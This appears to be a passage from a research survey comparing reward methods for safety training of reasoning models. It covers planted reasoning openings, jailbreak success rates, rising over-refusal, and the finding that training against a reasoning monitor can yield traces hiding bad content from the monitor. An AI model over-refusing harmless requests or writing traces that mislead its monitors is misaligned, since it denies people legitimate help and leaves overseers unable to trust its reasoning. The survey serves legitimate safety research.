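The planted reasoning has to be wrong for the model to learn safety from it. When Peng and colleagues planted safe reasoning on harmful prompts, the model became less safe than one trained without planted reasoning, probably because it could earn the reward by following the planted opening. Planting flawed openings on every harmful prompt also worked less well than planting them on half, since the model got no practice at starting safely. Longer openings improved safety up to about 500 words, but at 700 both safety and helpfulness declined.

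### Keeping the reasoning harmless

Other researchers regard harmful reasoning before a safe answer as a fault to remove. *One Model, Two Modes* uses separate advantages, as SEAR does, but for the opposite purpose. When the reasoning contains harmful content but the answer is safe, the reasoning tokens get a reward of −0.4 while the answer tokens keep the usual 0.6, so the update can discourage the harmful reasoning without discouraging the safe answer.

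In *One Model, Two Modes*, the share of responses with harmful content anywhere in the trace or answer fell from 31–35% to 15–18% across three models. The traces stayed at least as long as before, which is some evidence that penalizing harmful reasoning needn't make a model stop thinking. But over-refusal increased. The share of suspicious-looking but harmless prompts that the models answered both with and without reasoning fell by five to eight percentage points.

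Zhou, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models*, use the term "deceptive safety alignment" for any mismatch between the safety of the reasoning and that of the answer. The term covers a safe answer after unsafe reasoning and an unsafe answer after safe reasoning, and it doesn't imply an intent to deceive. Their method, SARA, rewards a model for recognizing harm early. If the first sentence that recognizes the harm and turns away from it comes after k of the trace's N sentences, the reward on a harmful prompt is

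R = ½ · R_trace · (1 − k/N) + ½ · R_answer

where R_trace and R_answer are safety scores from 0 to 1. Take a trace of 20 sentences with a safety score of 0.8, followed by a fully safe answer. If the model recognizes the harm after two sentences, the reward is 0.86. If it does so after 14, the reward is 0.62. SARA combines these parts into one score per rollout. That is less likely to cause trouble than in SEAR, because the parts all favour safer text.

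Zhou and colleagues compared SARA with RECAP. Both methods planted flawed reasoning in half of the training prompts, so the comparison mainly tests the reward. When the researchers planted harmful openings in an 8B model's traces, the model showed awareness of the harm in 75.1% of its traces after training with SARA, compared with 57.8% after RECAP. Safe answers were slightly less common with SARA, at 97.4% against 99.4%. Part of SARA's lead on the traces is expected, because the same kind of judge supplied the training reward and helped measure the result.

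The effect on over-refusal depended on the model. On OR-Bench's hard prompts, SARA raised the 8B model's helpfulness score from 67.6% to 91.2%, while RECAP left it almost unchanged at 67.0%. For a 14B model, the score was higher with RECAP (99.6%) than with SARA (96.8%).

The disagreement with SEAR is smaller than the word "deceptive" implies. Zhou and colleagues count a whole trace as safe if any sentence in it recognizes the harm and refuses, stops or redirects on that basis. A SEAR trace that explores a harmful plan and then explicitly rejects it would pass this test, but it would receive a lower reward under SARA because the rejection comes late and follows harmful text. The consistency rule in *SAVeR²*, which requires the answer to follow from the trace, would also allow this change from exploring to rejecting if the model makes it before starting to answer.

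### Matching the depth of reasoning to the risk

*RAPO* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) focuses on how much a model thinks about safety. The paper argues that a complicated request can hide a harmful aim among many other details, so a single sentence of caution may have little effect on the answer. Using a simplified mathematical model that treats a prompt as a mixture of concepts, it proves that the number of safety judgments needed for a refusal grows at least in proportion to the number of harmless concepts around the harmful one.

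Their measurements of Qwen3-1.7B fit this argument. They used harmful prompts at three levels of complexity. At the simplest level, sentences about safety made up 55% of the reasoning before refusals and 27% before harmful answers. At the most complex level, the shares were 25% and 6%. But a model that is already going to refuse will probably write more about safety, so the correlation doesn't show that more safety reasoning causes refusals.

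RAPO first fine-tunes the model to begin each trace with a separate paragraph about safety. During reinforcement learning, a judge rates the prompt's complexity and then scores that paragraph:

| Safety reasoning | Reward |
|---|---|
| Right depth for the prompt | 1 |
| Too shallow | 0 |
| Longer than the prompt needs | 0 |
| Irrelevant or incoherent | −1 |

A second reward gives +1 for refusing a harmful request or helping with a harmless one, and −1 otherwise. The two rewards are added, so a correct refusal earns 2 if its reasoning has the right depth and 1 if its reasoning is shallow. Excessive reasoning gets a reasoning score of zero, which is meant to stop the policy from earning more just by writing more.

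Wei and colleagues compared RAPO with TARS using the same starting models and training prompts. The table shows how often WildJailbreak attacks succeeded and how often the models complied with XSTest's harmless prompts.

| Starting model | Attacks, untrained | Attacks, TARS | Attacks, RAPO | Compliance, untrained | Compliance, TARS | Compliance, RAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 62.3% | 35.3% | 7.4% | 99.2% | 92.0% | 90.4% |
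| Qwen3-1.7B | 70.9% | 26.7% | 15.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | 91.2% |
| DeepSeek distilled, 1.5B | 68.7% | 44.6% | 5.6% | 96.0% | 92.4% | 93.6% |

RAPO was much safer than TARS but refused slightly more harmless prompts on two of the three models. The evidence therefore supports using RAPO to defend against complex attacks more than using it to reduce over-refusal.

The depth reward seems to help only when combined with the answer reward. On the 1.7B model, attacks succeeded 34.4% of the time with the depth reward alone, 22.3% with the answer reward alone and 15.8% with both. The model also seldom matched the depth of its reasoning to the risk. In the last round of training, the judge rated 22% of its safety paragraphs as the right depth and 76% as too shallow.

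### Objections to rewarding harmful reasoning

People other than the developer may read a trace. *Chain of Risk* (2026) points out that if a trace is visible, logged or passed to other tools, a final refusal no longer contains the harm. In one of Kim and Kumar's examples, SEAR responds to a prompt about blackmail by developing a blackmail plan in its trace. It notes that the plan is illegal, returns to it and finally decides to refuse. Its answer is a standard refusal with advice for victims, which it could have written without the plan.

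Kim and Kumar acknowledge in their ethics statement that the reasoning could be harmful, and say that the model is only for research. A company could hide the reasoning traces of a model it runs itself, but if it released the weights, anyone running the model could read the traces. The cap on the exploration reward removes the model's incentive to explore further, but doesn't make the reasoning it has already written safe.

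Harmful reasoning may also spread to other prompts, because the same parameters produce all the traces. SEAR depends on some spread, since it rewards exploration only on prompts labelled harmful but aims to improve judgment on ambiguous ones. Results with the summed reward showed that this influence can have unwanted effects. SEAR's scores on general tasks held up better than those of the other versions, and another model rated its reasoning on ordinary instructions as about as relevant as that of TARS (0.762 and 0.767 out of 1). Neither test measures how much harmful content appears in the traces for harmless prompts.

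The hardest objection to answer is that rewarding the trace can undermine monitoring. Developers read traces to learn what a model is doing, but a reward on the trace encourages the model to write whatever scores well. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* cites a 2025 OpenAI finding that training against a monitor of the reasoning can produce traces with bad content that the monitor misses. This is a direct concern for methods that penalize harmful reasoning. With SEAR, the more likely problem is that the model writes harmful text because it earns a reward, so a monitor flags traces that reveal little about the answer.

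Leaving the reasoning trace unscored doesn't guarantee that it stays informative. The same paper finds that a model trained to write safe-looking answers may start to write safe-looking reasoning too. Such reasoning can also make a safe answer more likely, and then an answer reward reinforces both. SEAR's separate advantages should prevent this reinforcement on harmful prompts, because the reasoning tokens get no credit for the answer, but SEAR does this by rewarding the reasoning itself.

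Kim and Kumar respond to the suspicion that SEAR only adds stock harmful text. After reading one of SEAR's traces, a judge model always picked out the right prompt from ten candidates. It also rated SEAR's traces on harmful prompts as slightly more relevant than TARS's. These results show that the reasoning is about the request, but they don't show that the answer depends on the reasoning.

Robustness to planted reasoning makes this harder to settle. Peng and colleagues found that RECAP models usually answered safely even when harmful text replaced the entire trace. That is desirable under attack, but it means that someone reading the trace would often have predicted the wrong answer. The trace is misleading if a model abandons the harmful reasoning only when it starts to answer, rather than within the trace, where a reader could see the change.

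None of these studies compares SEAR directly with RECAP, SARA, RAPO or the method in *One Model, Two Modes*. SEAR scored higher than SafeKey, an earlier method that trains models to reason safely from the start, but the two methods differ in more than how they treat harmful reasoning. TARS is a baseline for both SEAR and RAPO, but the scores aren't comparable because Wei and colleagues apply their safety classifier to the trace as well as the answer, so it would count many of SEAR's successful explorations as failures.

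It is also unknown whether the exploration has to be harmful. Kim and Kumar acknowledge that other kinds might reduce over-refusal more. A reward for weighing the innocent and harmful readings of a request would be closer to their stated aim than a reward for harmful content. Researchers could compare the two rewards by training the same starting model on the same prompts with separate advantages, changing only the reasoning reward.
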